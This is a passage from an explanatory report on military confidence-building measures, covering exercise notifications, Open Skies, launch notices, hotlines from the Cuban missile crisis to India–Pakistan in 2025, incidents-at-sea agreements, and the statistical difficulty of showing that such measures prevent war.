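The method of counting troops is also open to dispute. In March 2015 Russia held a surprise check of its Northern Fleet and other forces, involving 38,000 troops, more than 55 warships and submarines, and 3,360 pieces of equipment. According to TASS, the Russian state news agency, a senior defence official said that the numbers did not exceed the Vienna Document's levels for advance notice. The rules count land forces that exercise together under a single command, so a government can leave out sailors or divide one large drill into several smaller ones. Troop movements on this scale may still alarm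 neighbouring states, even if the rules do not require notice.

Zapad 2025, a joint exercise that Russia and Belarus held from 12 to 16 September 2025, shows how governments now use these practices. Belarus first said that about 13,000 troops would take part on its territory, then said in May that it would cut the number by roughly half and move the main activities away from its western border. Foreign observers, including American officers, attended at its invitation. Belarus reported that about 7,000 troops took part there, fewer than the Vienna Document's threshold for notification. President Putin put the total at 100,000. Both figures can be true, because Putin's included troops on ships and at training grounds across Russia, but observers in Belarus could see only a small part of the exercise.

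The openness did little to calm Poland, which closed its border with Belarus during the exercise. Russian drones had entered Polish airspace a few days earlier, and in February 2022 Russian troops who had come to Belarus for an announced exercise had invaded Ukraine from there. An announcement that reassures a trusting neighbour may leave a distrustful one almost as alarmed as before. In the calculation above, a government that initially put the chance of attack at 20 per cent instead of 5 per cent would still put it at 29 per cent after an announced movement. If it also thought that attackers announced two-thirds of their movements instead of one-third, the figure would be 45 per cent.

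### Open Skies

Aerial observation lets governments see each other's territory for themselves without waiting for a notice. President Eisenhower proposed in July 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union allow reconnaissance flights over each other's territory. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, Moscow rejected the idea as a cover for extensive spying. President George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989, and NATO and the Warsaw Pact began negotiations in February 1990. Governments signed the Open Skies Treaty in March 1992, after the Pact had dissolved, and the treaty took effect in January 2002.

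The Open Skies Treaty allows members to make unarmed observation flights over each other's entire territory at short notice. Officers from the observed country join the flight, and all members can obtain the pictures. The Arms Control Association counts more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019. By 2020, the United States had flown over Russia nearly 200 times, and Russia had flown over the United States about 70 times.

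Satellites can take more detailed pictures without anybody's permission, so Open Skies flights added little to what the United States or Russia could learn. Smaller members gained more, because many had no satellites of their own. The shared pictures are also useful in diplomacy. A government that relies on a secret satellite may be unwilling to publish its evidence, and others may suspect that it has selected or altered the images. But both sides know when, where and with what camera an Open Skies photograph was taken.

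Members disagreed about how fully Russia complied. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021) lists American complaints that Russia had restricted flights over Moscow, over Kaliningrad (Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania), and near the Georgian regions of South Ossetia and Abkhazia. The restrictions covered some of the places other members most wanted to observe. The United States cited Russia's failure to comply when it left the treaty in November 2020, according to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*.

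Russia then asked the remaining members to promise that they would not pass pictures of Russia to the United States, and that they would allow flights over American bases on their territory. Its worry about the pictures was understandable, since the United States could have kept getting them from its allies while closing its own skies to Russian flights. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, also reports that Russia stopped its own flights and imposed quarantine rules that in practice prevented timely inspections. Russia left the treaty in December 2021.

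### Missile launches

A government that detects a ballistic missile may have only minutes to interpret it, whereas it has weeks to interpret a neighbour's tank exercise. In May 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to announce every launch of a long-range ballistic missile from land or a submarine. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notices go through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange messages about arms control.

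A false launch notice would be of little use to an attacker. A first strike meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces would require many missiles, not one, and radar crews can compare the announced missile's path with the launch and impact areas in the notice within minutes. The recipient can therefore check most of the notice without sending an inspector, which may help explain why the arrangement has lasted so long. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, but Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026) reports that the two countries still notify each other of launches. It also reports that Russia and China, and India and Pakistan, have made similar agreements.

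Rockets that carry satellites or scientific instruments can look much like missiles on radar, but the 1988 agreement does not cover them. Russia voluntarily gave notice of such launches for years, then stopped because the United States and others did not do the same. According to The Moscow Times' *US agrees to announce missile launches*, Washington agreed in 2010 to announce its commercial and NASA space launches as well as most of its missile launches, and a diplomat expected Moscow to resume its own notices.

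The best-known failure of launch notification involved a large scientific rocket that Norwegian and American researchers launched from Andøya, off northern Norway, on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia's foreign ministry about the launch weeks in advance, but the information did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. They saw a rocket climbing steeply from the direction of the Norwegian Sea, where American submarines might have been on patrol. A single missile from one of them could have been meant to blind Russia's radars before a larger attack.

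The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides opened the briefcase that would let him authorise a nuclear response. Within minutes, radar crews saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen. The danger is hard to judge. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time, but he was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and had reason to show that Russia's forces were alert. Relations with the United States were fairly good, so Russian leaders had little reason to expect an attack. During a severe crisis, the same radar track might have been harder to dismiss.

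Because the message was lost, the radar crew knew no more than if it had never been sent. A notice has to pass from the people who plan a launch to a ministry or embassy, then to the other country's armed forces, and finally to the officers on duty, who may never see it if one person leaves it on a desk. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to extend notification to space launches and many scientific rockets. They also agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share launch data, but it never opened.

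### When transparency does harm

Accurate information can encourage an attack as well as prevent one. Suppose an aggressive state will attack its neighbour only if it expects at least a 60 per cent chance of victory. Its chance is 80 per cent if the neighbour's army is weak and 30 per cent if that army is strong, but the state does not know which is true. If both seem equally likely, it estimates its chance at 55 per cent and does not attack. An honest exchange of data would lead it to attack whenever the neighbour's army was weak.

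A more reckless state might need only a 50 per cent chance of winning to attack. It would attack without any data, so exchanging data would protect the neighbour whenever the neighbour's army was strong. Transparency therefore restrains leaders who are too optimistic, but it can remove the doubt that holds back a cautious aggressor. The example leaves out bargaining, in which a state known to be weak might give up territory or influence to avoid war. That state would still have been better off keeping its weakness secret.

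Weak states have a reason to prefer secrecy, because transparency can expose their weakness. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a large Soviet missile force, and many Americans feared that their country had fallen behind. Satellite pictures then showed that the Soviet Union had very few long-range missiles, and in October 1961 an American defence official announced that the United States was far ahead. The discovery calmed American fears of a surprise attack but weakened Khrushchev's position. Many historians think he sent missiles to Cuba the following year partly to repair that position, though he also wanted to protect Cuba from an invasion.

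The same concern applies to new weapons. Miotto expects governments to keep flaws in their military AI secret, because admitting them could "reveal gaps in military effectiveness". States may be more willing to disclose where they deploy an armed drone than how often its software makes mistakes.

Transparency can also help an enemy choose targets. The Vienna data include the peacetime locations of military units, and aerial pictures show the layout of bases, bridges and power stations. When the United States announced that it would leave Open Skies, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using the pictures to plan strikes on critical infrastructure. Satellites could have supplied much of the same information, so the pictures probably added little to the risk for the United States. The added risk is greater for a small country whose attacker has accurate missiles but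 few satellites. Publishing the peacetime locations of units is less dangerous if they can move or disperse in a crisis.

An announcement may even show an opponent when to attack. Notice of an exercise reveals which brigades will be away from their usual posts, and data on planned military purchases can give a declining rival a motive for preventive war. Under the Vienna Document, a state must send the same notice to all participants, including the one it fears.

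Governments limit what they reveal by keeping some places closed. Under the Stockholm rules, the host does not have to show observers restricted sites. Inspectors may count the vehicles in a field, but they may not enter military vehicles, ships, aircraft or defence installations. Negotiators knew that an attacker could abuse these limits, so they required restricted areas to be as few and as small as possible, and barred states from using them to stop the inspection of a notifiable exercise.

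## How do hotlines and rules for military encounters stop incidents from escalating?

A hotline lets a government explain an unexpected event before the other side reacts. Governments issue notices and exchange data weeks or months ahead, so those measures don't cover sudden incidents such as a stray missile. Radar may show where the missile came from, but not whether anyone meant to fire it. The government responsible can often answer that question, and if the launch was an accident, it can say so over the hotline. It can also explain a movement that looks like preparation for war. If fighting has already begun, both governments can use the hotline to agree on limits or arrange a ceasefire.

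American and Russian officers kept a hotline during the Syrian civil war. On 7 February 2018, fighters who included Russian mercenaries attacked a post in eastern Syria that housed American troops. American officers called their Russian counterparts, who said the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft then bombed the attackers, killing about 100 by American estimates. The Russian answer was misleading at best, but it allowed both governments to avoid treating the battle as a clash between their armies.

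### Why leaders might believe the message

A hotline message can help after an accident, even though words alone changed nothing in Fearon's bargaining game, because the two sides' interests overlap more than they do in bargaining. If state B fires a missile by mistake, it wants state A to know, and A would rather learn the truth than start a war over an accident. Lying is also risky for B when A can check the story. If B blames a malfunction and a second missile follows, B loses its excuse, and A will doubt its next message.

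Suppose a missile from B has landed in A, and A puts the chance that B fired it deliberately at 40 per cent. B would call at once, name the launch site and promise to ground its other missiles after 90 per cent of accidents, but after only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. A's estimate therefore falls to 13 per cent if B calls and rises to 84 per cent if it doesn't. In the surprise-attack game, A struck once it put the chance of an attack by B above one third, so a prompt call could decide whether A waits.

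A would learn nothing from the call if attackers made it as often as states with no plan to attack, and attackers might call to gain time. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, warns that a dishonest government could use a hotline to deceive or threaten an opponent. Leaders may also pass on false information in good faith, because their own forces or allies have misled them. Once two states have a hotline, silence becomes more alarming, even if an officer simply forgot to call.

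### Message delays in the Cuban missile crisis

In mid-October 1962, American reconnaissance photographs showed that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, remove the missiles. The two men had no direct line of communication. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his embassy sent its coded telegrams through Western Union, whose messenger collected them by bicycle.

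On 26 October, Khrushchev sent a long letter suggesting that he would withdraw the missiles if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba. The American embassy in Moscow had to translate, encode and transmit it, and the last part reached Washington almost twelve hours after the embassy had received the letter. The next morning, before Kennedy had replied, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers could only guess why the terms had changed. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer, and his brother Robert privately told Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey would go too. On 28 October, Khrushchev announced his agreement over the radio because that was faster than sending a diplomatic telegram.

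Two incidents during the crisis needed a quicker explanation than these channels could provide. On 27 October an American U-2 lost its way near the North Pole and flew over Soviet territory. Kennedy explained the mistake only after Khrushchev complained the next day that his forces could have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. The American navy was also dropping small practice depth charges to make Soviet submarines surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but submarine officers later said they never received it. One of the submarines, B-59, carried a nuclear torpedo. A crew member later claimed that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied, though other veterans dispute this.

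A hotline could have helped with the U-2, but it would not have reached a submerged submarine. The delays also had some benefits. They gave both leaders time to think, and the gap between Khrushchev's letters made it easier for Kennedy to answer the one he preferred.

### The Moscow–Washington hotline

The United States proposed a direct link in December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963. They signed the agreement on 20 June, and the link opened on 30 August. According to Miller, the agreement was the first on arms control between the two countries alone.

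The original hotline was a pair of teletype machines, not the red telephone shown in films. Written messages gave translators time to work and leaders time to consider a reply. The cable was easy to damage, and it was cut by a bulldozer in Denmark and a farmer's plough in Finland. The two governments added a satellite connection in 1978 and fax machines by 1986, then switched to email in 2008. The political scientist Desmond Ball warned in 1991 that the link would probably not survive a nuclear war, when leaders would need it to stop the fighting.

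The hotline's first major use came in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet forces nearby could see the aircraft and, without this explanation, might have thought that the United States was joining the war.

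Two days later the messages were much less calming. Johnson had assured Kosygin that Israel was stopping its attack on Syria, but Kosygin's own information contradicted this. He threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours, and Johnson ordered the American Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. Miller concludes that the hotline made the crisis worse at this point. But Kosygin could have sent the threat by another route, and the threat gave Washington a reason to press Israel to stop. The danger passed partly because Israel had by then captured the Golan Heights, the part of Syria it wanted.

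The hotline's speed also had a drawback. Miller cites research that found leaders in 1967 took no account of an important meeting between diplomats because hotline messages moved faster than the diplomats' reports.

The hotline played a smaller part in the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. On 23 October, Leonid Brezhnev used it to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire, and President Nixon replied that he would press Israel to comply. But Brezhnev sent his most alarming message through Ambassador Dobrynin the next evening, warning that Soviet troops might intervene alone. That night the United States raised the alert level of its forces around the world, including its nuclear forces, but did not use the hotline to explain that the alert was a warning and not preparation for an attack. Soviet leaders chose not to respond with an alert, and the crisis eased within a day.

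### Carter and Brezhnev

President Carter and Brezhnev used the hotline for disputes that neither side expected to lead directly to war. *Emotion norm violations in small communities* (Simon and Simon, 2024) examines the 10 to 12 messages the two leaders sent each other between 1977 and 1980. Carter started all six exchanges.

| Date | Subject | Brezhnev's response |
|---|---|---|
| March 1977 | Talks on limiting nuclear weapons | Answered through ordinary channels |
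| October 1978 | Civil war in Lebanon | Offered to cooperate |
| February 1979 | China's invasion of Vietnam | Told Carter to address his appeals to China |
| September 1979 | Soviet brigade in Cuba | Refused to discuss removing it |
| December 1979 | Soviet invasion of Afghanistan | Rejected Carter's demand to withdraw |
| December 1980 | Possible Soviet intervention in Poland | Did not reply |

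Simon and Simon compared each exchange with the understood rules for the hotline: leaders should use it privately, in a superpower emergency, and to look for a joint solution. None of the exchanges concerned such an emergency, so each broke at least one rule. After the first message, Soviet officials privately asked Carter not to use the link that way again. Carter later discussed Brezhnev's reply about Afghanistan on television and called it false.

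The researchers also coded the emotions in the messages and found that expressions of hope and respect gave way to anger and suspicion. They argue that the hotline works because leaders treat it as an exception to their usual distrust, and that careless use weakens this trust. Carter's message about Vietnam shows how a reassurance can fail. China had invaded Vietnam two weeks after its leader, Deng Xiaoping, visited Washington, and Carter wanted Brezhnev to know that the United States had not helped plan the invasion. But he lectured Brezhnev about restraint without saying so, and Brezhnev asked in reply whether the timing was a "simple coincidence".

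The evidence that misuse damaged the hotline is weaker. Relations were getting worse for other reasons, above all the invasion of Afghanistan, and angry messages would be expected in any channel. The Lebanon exchange also broke the rule about emergencies, yet it went well, probably because both leaders wanted the violence to end. Brezhnev's silence over Poland came after Carter had lost the presidential election. Since no direct superpower crisis followed, nobody learned whether Brezhnev would still have believed an urgent message from Carter.

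### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

A ship's captain who sees an aircraft diving towards him cannot wait for a president to send a message over a hotline. Rules for encounters set out in advance what crews should avoid, so a captain is less likely to mistake a routine manoeuvre for an attack.

American and Soviet crews often endangered each other in the 1960s by flying low over each other's ships, aiming weapons at them and sometimes ramming them. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while making close passes by an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. The United States proposed talks in 1968. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes the talks' success to the naval staffs who conducted them, because they treated the problem as practical and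 kept it out of political view.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, requires their ships to keep well clear of each other. A ship watching another must stay far enough away not to endanger it. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine searchlights at a ship's bridge. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships, and other vessels must not hinder a carrier launching or landing aircraft. When ships manoeuvre in sight of each other, they use signals from an international code, so a captain can announce a turn without speaking the other crew's language.

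Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The navies report incidents through the naval attachés in each capital and meet once a year to discuss them. The first meeting led to a 1973 protocol that banned simulated attacks on civilian ships.

The annual review gave officers a way to complain without starting a diplomatic dispute. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the American navy accused Soviet forces of repeatedly harassing the *Harlan County*, a ship observing their exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the American navy, Admiral Thomas Hayward, considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a Pentagon lawyer objected that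 the review was the proper place to seek redress. The Americans attended but skipped the lavish social programme. In 1983 the navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet crews had stopped several practices after American complaints. The Americans had also changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers.

The incident figures are less certain than the agreement's reputation suggests. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years, but it takes these numbers from a later article, not from naval records. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of a book by Winkler, says the book lists more than 300 reportable incidents with Soviet, Russian and Chinese forces since 1972. At 40 a year, the total would have passed 300 within eight years, so the two counts probably use different definitions of an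 incident.

The American and Soviet navies both reported fewer dangerous encounters, but relations were also improving in 1972 and the American war in Vietnam was ending. Stronger evidence comes from October 1973, when nearly 150 of their warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them, despite the nuclear alert.

The rules do less to restrain a government that wants a confrontation. In 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships off Crimea because Moscow rejected their right to sail there. In February 2017, a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* at more than 500 knots, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Russian officials have long wanted the agreement to set minimum distances, but the American navy has refused, preferring a general duty to behave safely. A fixed distance would make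 violations easier to prove, particularly now that ships can measure and film them, but pilots might treat it as permission to fly up to the limit.

### American and Chinese forces

The United States and China chose a weaker arrangement. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 set up meetings about safety at sea but contained no detailed rules of conduct. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days after their emergency landing. *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths, 2010) concludes that the agreement did not help prevent or resolve the incident.

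Griffiths favours stronger arrangements for managing such encounters, but Pedrozo opposes a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement. Washington and Moscow both wanted their navies to operate freely on the high seas, whereas China objects to foreign military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast. Pedrozo also notes that rules for navies do not bind the other vessels China uses. In March 2009, two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels stopped in front of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and forced it to brake sharply. He also argued that an agreement would flatter a much weaker Chinese navy. This objection is less convincing now that China has more warships than the United States, but the other two still apply.

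In April 2014, both countries and other Pacific naval powers adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which provides common signals and advises crews not to aim weapons at each other.

| | US–Soviet agreement, 1972 | US–China agreement, 1998 | Code for unplanned encounters, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detailed rules of conduct | Yes | No | Yes |
| Covers coast guards and fishing boats | Only bans simulated attacks on civilian ships | No rules for them | No |
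| Review | Annual meeting of the two navies | Regular meetings of defence officials | No separate US–China review |

The code has made routine radio contact easier, but it has not ended deliberate harassment. In September 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of the American destroyer *Decatur* in the South China Sea. In 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blames the American patrols, which it wants to stop and which, in its view, safety rules protect.

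The same disagreement affects the hotlines between the two countries. Walker and Facini's *Atlas of Crisis Communications* (2022) found no sign that the two presidents had ever used the one they agreed in 1997, even after the Belgrade embassy bombing of 1999. The defence ministries have had their own line since 2008 but have rarely used it.

On 4 February 2023, an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately requested a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Beijing may have wanted to show its anger, or officials may have been unable to agree on what Wei should say. The refusal had no military consequences, because the balloon carried no weapons and neither side was preparing to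 fight. An unanswered call would be much more dangerous after a collision between warships near Taiwan.

### India and Pakistan

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew about 120 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It carried no live warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan's military announced the crash the next day, but India did not publicly admit the accident until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately. India later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedures.

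India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests in advance, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles. Pacific Forum credits the success of such launch agreements to their modest and clearly defined scope, which also leaves gaps like this one. A wider agreement would not have helped, because nobody can give advance notice of an accident. India needed to call within minutes, and the two armies already had a hotline between their directors of military operations. Pakistan's restraint probably had more to do with the circumstances, since a single missile that did little damage during a fairly quiet period did not look like the start of a war.

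The army hotline was more useful in May 2025. Gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April, and India blamed groups based in Pakistan, which denied involvement. India attacked targets in Pakistan on 7 May. India's director of military operations, Rajiv Ghai, later said he tried to explain the strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, Kashif Abdullah, but was told to expect a severe response. Over the next three days, the two countries attacked each other with drones and missiles, and struck air bases.

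On the afternoon of 10 May, Abdullah called Ghai, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Indian time. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held, and the officers spoke again on 12 May. The two governments disagree about who first asked for the ceasefire. President Trump claimed that American mediation had produced it, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. The end of the fighting therefore cannot be credited to the hotline alone. But the hotline let two officers who could give orders to their forces fix an exact time, which a public appeal from a third country could not have done.

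### What a channel needs to work

The person who answers a hotline must have the authority to act or be able to reach someone who does. Ghai and Abdullah, the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations, could order their armies to stop firing once their governments had agreed. China's defence minister has less control over operations than the American defence secretary, because the Communist Party's Central Military Commission commands the armed forces. An officer who needs the commission's approval before speaking may not answer the call in time.

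American and Soviet operators tested the Moscow–Washington hotline every hour with passages from books and other harmless texts, so they would quickly notice a fault. India and Pakistan's military operations staffs normally speak every week. Walker and Facini describe the two countries' army line as historically noisy and unreliable, and report that experts think a separate line between the foreign ministries has fallen out of use.

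Whether a recipient trusts a message depends more on the accuracy of earlier messages than on friendship. Kosygin had little reason to believe Johnson's assurances about Syria once his own information contradicted them. A sender can make a claim easier to believe by including details the other side can check, such as an aircraft's course or when a unit will withdraw.

The last requirement is a willingness to use the link, which does not depend on equipment. If each of these four conditions held in 80 per cent of crises, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41 per cent. In practice they are likely to fail together, because a government that distrusts its opponent is less likely to answer or to let its officers speak freely.

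Governments also cut contact to punish each other. After Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the American House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled talks between military commanders and meetings under the 1998 agreement. They resumed only after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In 1980, American officials considered delaying a meeting because of the dispute over the *Harlan County*, but the Pentagon accepted its lawyer's argument that a dispute over dangerous behaviour was a reason to hold it.

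## Have confidence-building measures made war less likely?

Hotlines and rules for military encounters have helped calm some dangerous incidents, but that doesn't show they have prevented a war. Nobody can say, for instance, how the American and Soviet fleets would have behaved in October 1973 without the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Researchers can compare states that adopted such measures with states that did not, but governments choose when to sign, and their reasons also affect the risk of war, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the measures.

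### The selection problem

Some governments sign confidence-building agreements because relations are already improving. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in 1986, when Mikhail Gorbachev was also seeking better relations with the West, so the inspections alone do not explain the calm that followed in Europe. Other governments sign because a crisis has frightened them, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis.

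Either motive can mislead a researcher who simply counts wars. Suppose half of all pairs of rival states are becoming friendlier and have a 5 per cent risk of war over the next ten years, while the other half are tense and have a 20 per cent risk. The table shows what the researcher would find in two imaginary worlds.

| | Pairs with measures that go to war | Pairs without measures that go to war |
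|---|---|---|
| Measures have no effect; 80% of friendlier pairs and 20% of tense pairs sign | 8% | 17% |
| Measures halve the risk; 20% of friendlier pairs and 80% of tense pairs sign | 8.5% | 8% |

Comparing how often war breaks out among states that signed confidence-building measures and states that didn't can make useless measures seem to halve the risk if mostly friendlier states sign, or hide a real halving of the risk if mostly tense states do.

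The balance of power may also affect which states agree to confidence-building measures. According to the Peace Research Center Prague, Tobias Risse found that weaker states are less willing to support arms control when their rival is a major power. If they are equally wary of confidence-building measures, few will have been tested between a strong state and a weak one.

### The Tübingen data

The largest attempt to record these agreements is *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, by Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, from the University of Tübingen in Germany. It lists 187 bilateral treaties, 61 multilateral treaties and 55 international organisations, 303 in all, covering 125 pairs of rival states between 1945 and 2006. It includes pairs that distrusted each other but never fought, because successful measures might have prevented them from fighting.

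The researchers scored each agreement from 1 to 5 on how effective they expected it to be. They reasoned that a state with hostile plans would be less willing to accept a burdensome commitment, so a more burdensome one should inspire more confidence.

| Score | What states agree to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchange information once | A declaration of peaceful intentions |
| 2 | Accept a single limit on their behaviour | India and Pakistan's 1992 declaration against chemical weapons |
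| 3 | Exchange information regularly | The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement |
| 4 | Accept continuing limits, with verification | Argentina and Brazil's 1991 agreement on peaceful nuclear energy |
| 5 | Integrate part of their defence or foreign policy | NATO membership |

These scores measure how much an agreement demands, not whether it worked. One example with a score of 5 is a 1989 air defence agreement between the United States and West Germany. By then the former enemies had been allies for more than thirty years, so the agreement resulted from their good relations and can hardly have caused them. Greece and Turkey have both belonged to NATO since 1952, but they still came close to war several times.

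The data also contain little information on whether governments kept their promises. Bernauer and colleagues usually did not record when a state left an agreement, because they considered this rare, so a treaty that one side ignored would usually still count. They also recorded only formal, public agreements, not unilateral steps or informal understandings between armed forces.

When the manual appeared in 2010, the Tübingen group had a paper under review which argued that confidence-building measures were the "missing link" in the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight each other. Researchers have yet to produce a widely accepted estimate from the dataset of how much the measures reduce the risk of war. Even a careful analysis might not produce one, because wars are so rare. The data contain 5,959 observations, each covering one pair of rivals in one year. Suppose that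 measures were in place in half of these observations, that the risk of war without them was 1 per cent a year, and that they cut it by a quarter. Researchers would expect about 22 wars in the half with measures and 30 in the other half. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about three times in ten.

### Arms control and ceasefires

Some evidence comes from agreements that do more than build confidence. A comparative study of 22 agreements on conventional forces in Europe, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the 2015 Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, examines whether an agreement lasts longer when an outside body helps to carry it out. The study covers only binding limits on forces, not confidence-building measures, but the question matters for both.

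The study scored each agreement's success from 0 to 1, based mainly on how long it lasted, whether its members later went to war, and why. It then looked for combinations of four conditions that were associated with success or failure. The four conditions were a rivalry between great powers, limits on a country's total forces, a demilitarised area, and an outside body with real authority. Thirteen agreements received the full score, five a partial score and four a zero.

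| Type of agreement | Number | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power rivals, with limits on total forces | 8 | 2 |
| Great-power rivals, without such limits | 7 | 6 |
| No great-power rivalry | 7 | 5 |
| Outside body with substantial authority | 10 | 8 |
| Little or no outside authority | 12 | 5 |

Limits on total forces may fail more often because technology and alliances change while the limits stay the same. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, for example, balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, which soon dissolved. A rule that keeps troops off one island is easier to maintain, but the stakes are lower. The demilitarisation of Spitsbergen in the Arctic has lasted more than a century without doing much to reduce the wider rivalries among the treaty's members.

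The Kosovo agreement of 1999, the Georgian ceasefire of 2008 and the Minsk agreements all had the same scores on the four conditions, yet only Minsk failed. Russia apparently cared more about controlling Ukraine than about overturning the other two settlements, and no feature of the agreements reflects that. The definition of success is also generous, since the Georgian ceasefire was scored as a full success although Russian forces still hold two of Georgia's regions.

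Research on ceasefires between states deals with the selection problem more directly. One statistical study found that peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, even after controlling for how decisive the victory was, how heavy the losses were and how strong the two sides were. Demilitarised zones, outside guarantees, peacekeepers and joint commissions for settling disputes all seemed to help, but later work found that agreements dealing only with arms control did not. This is probably the best statistical evidence that the content of an agreement affects the risk of war. But states that have just fought have learned a lot about each other's strength and resolve, so the result may not apply to rivals that have not yet fought.

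### The evidence on hotlines

Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, a review for charitable donors, found little empirical evidence on whether hotlines work. Washington and Moscow have never published a full list of when they have used theirs, and governments choose which messages to declassify. Researchers could test hotlines in war games by giving them to only some players, but such experiments seem to be lacking.

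The messages from the Six-Day War of 1967 are an exception because all of them are now public. By one count, about 86 per cent were attempts to manage the crisis, 5 per cent were threats and the rest were mixed or unclear. But the count doesn't measure how their readers reacted. Kosygin's single threat of military action probably affected American decisions more than many of the reassuring messages did.

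Founders Pledge nevertheless argues that hotlines could be very valuable, because a nuclear war would kill so many people. For example, if a war broke out that would otherwise kill 100 million people, a working hotline with a 1 per cent chance of ending it early enough to save half of them would save 500,000 lives on average. However, existing hotlines may not survive the nuclear explosions or cyberattacks in such a war. The most important pairs of rivals already have hotlines, and Founders Pledge expects little benefit from adding more. It recommends finding out why China does not answer its hotlines in a crisis.

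### How far states carry out cyber measures

States have also adopted confidence-building measures for cyberspace, where a government may not know who attacked its networks or whether an intruder meant to spy or cause damage. These measures include naming emergency contact points, exchanging national strategies and holding joint exercises or workshops. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a December 2025 study by the European think tank interface, examines how governments carry them out in six organisations: the OSCE, the United Nations, the Organization of American States, the ASEAN Regional Forum, the West African bloc ECOWAS and an Asian conference on confidence-building.

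The study found that states agree on measures more easily than they carry them out. Negotiators concentrated on wording that everyone could accept and left the practical details for later. Many governments also lack the staff and expertise to take part. Measures that produce something definite, such as a list of contact points, are the easiest to monitor, and the organisations often publish their progress.

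interface distinguishes explicit implementation, such as naming a contact point because a measure requires it, from implicit implementation, when a government does something useful for other reasons. A country that writes a cybersecurity strategy for its own purposes may therefore count as carrying out a measure. Including such cases gives a fuller picture of what governments do, but it also makes it harder to tell what the measures themselves changed. Nor does a complete list of contact points show that anyone will believe the person who calls.

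### Ukraine's requests in February 2022

In November 2021 Russia began to mass troops near Ukraine for the second time that year. Under the Vienna Document, a state can ask another to explain unusual military activity. If it does not get a satisfactory explanation within 48 hours, it can call a meeting with that state, and then a meeting of all the members.

Ukraine began the OSCE's risk reduction procedure on 11 February 2022. According to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*, Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba asked Russia for the purpose of its activities, their exact locations and when they would end. He also asked which units, commanders and equipment were involved.

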